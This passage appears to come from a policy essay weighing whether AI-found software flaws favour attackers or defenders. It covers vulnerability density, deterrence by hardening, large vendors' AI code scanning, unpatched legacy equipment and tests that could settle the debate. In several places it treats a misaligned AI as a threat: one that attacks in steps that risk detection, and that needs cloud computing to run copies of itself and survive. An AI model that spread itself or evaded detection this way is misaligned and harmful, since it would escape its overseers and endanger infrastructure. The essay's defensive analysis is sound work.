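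*Vulnerability Abundance* (Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos, 2026) recounts the security researcher Dan Geer's view that if flaws are sparse, each fix reduces the danger, but if they are dense, one more fix is "essentially irrelevant to security". The paper proves that a program can contain infinitely many flaws by presenting a program that keeps generating them, but this has little bearing on ordinary software, which nobody designs that way. It also cites a study of the operating system OpenBSD, whose older code yielded fewer flaws over seven and a half years, which is encouraging for old code that people still maintain.

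#### The case for partial hardening

Optimists can reply that defenders don't need to remove every flaw. Majumdar and Chavan show that a defender can deter an attacker by making the search for weaknesses cost more than the attacker expects to gain. This should work well against criminals. A misaligned AI could value success much more highly, but hardening would still make it use more computing power and time, and might force it to take more steps. If each step carries a 20% chance of detection, an attack with two steps has a 36% chance of being caught and one with five has a 67% chance. Detection helps only if someone responds to the alarm, and OpenAI took more than a week to respond in the Hugging Face incident.

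A few companies can also protect a great many people at once. Microsoft, Apple and Google can send automatic updates to billions of devices without requiring a hospital or town to pay for the patch. They and other large vendors are using AI to search their own code. Grieco (2026), Cisco's chief security officer, says in *How AI can transform cybersecurity research* that the company scanned 1.8 billion lines in eight weeks and that the work would have taken a world-class team eight years. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* describes an AI system that helped find 16 new flaws in Windows, four of them critical.

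Concentration may matter a great deal if a misaligned AI needs large amounts of computing power to run copies of itself, because much of that power belongs to a few cloud companies with the money and motive to defend it. Protecting these companies could make it harder for the AI to survive and grow, though it would not stop the AI from shutting down water systems. But concentration also creates risk. Geer and other researchers argued that when most computers run the same operating system, they share the same flaws, so one mistake at a dominant vendor can expose them all.

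The reply is persuasive for phones, browsers and cloud services but weakest for old equipment, where the budget is also largest and the law slowest. For example, Pogorelec reports that Siemens has identified building controllers affected by the flaws Forescout found, while other vendors are still investigating. If a manufacturer has discontinued a product, there may be no vendor left to patch it.

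### What would change each side's mind

The most direct test would be for a government to ask a random sample of 200 small utilities and hospitals each year for permission to attack them with the best open-weight model, under controls that protected their services. If the model still got into a third of them in 2028, after patches and cheap scanners had been available for two years, people who expect defenders to win should concede that better tools were not enough. If it got into only one or two, without large new grants or broader laws, people who expect markets to underinvest should concede that falling costs had produced most of the improvement.

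The test could more easily weaken the optimists' case than reassure the pessimists. Even if none of the 200 operators were breached, the true share of vulnerable operators could be as high as 1.5%, or 900 of the 60,000 in America. Someone who believes that ten soft targets are enough for attackers could reasonably remain worried. But they should then say which ten, because a government could afford to protect a short list of critical systems.

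If organisations fully fixed 80% or 90% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue, up from 26% in 2025, and mostly did so within days, that would be strong evidence against the claim that operators leave known flaws open. If large vendors scanned the same code repeatedly with better models and kept finding as many critical flaws as before, the optimists would have to give up the idea that AI is working through a limited stock of flaws.

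The premise about law and public money would be wrong if governments began spending around $2 billion a year on American operators, or an equivalent amount elsewhere, and the engineers to do the work could be found. It would also be wrong if the gap between private and open-weight models grew to several years and leading companies reliably contained their own systems, because the slower laws would then have time to take effect.
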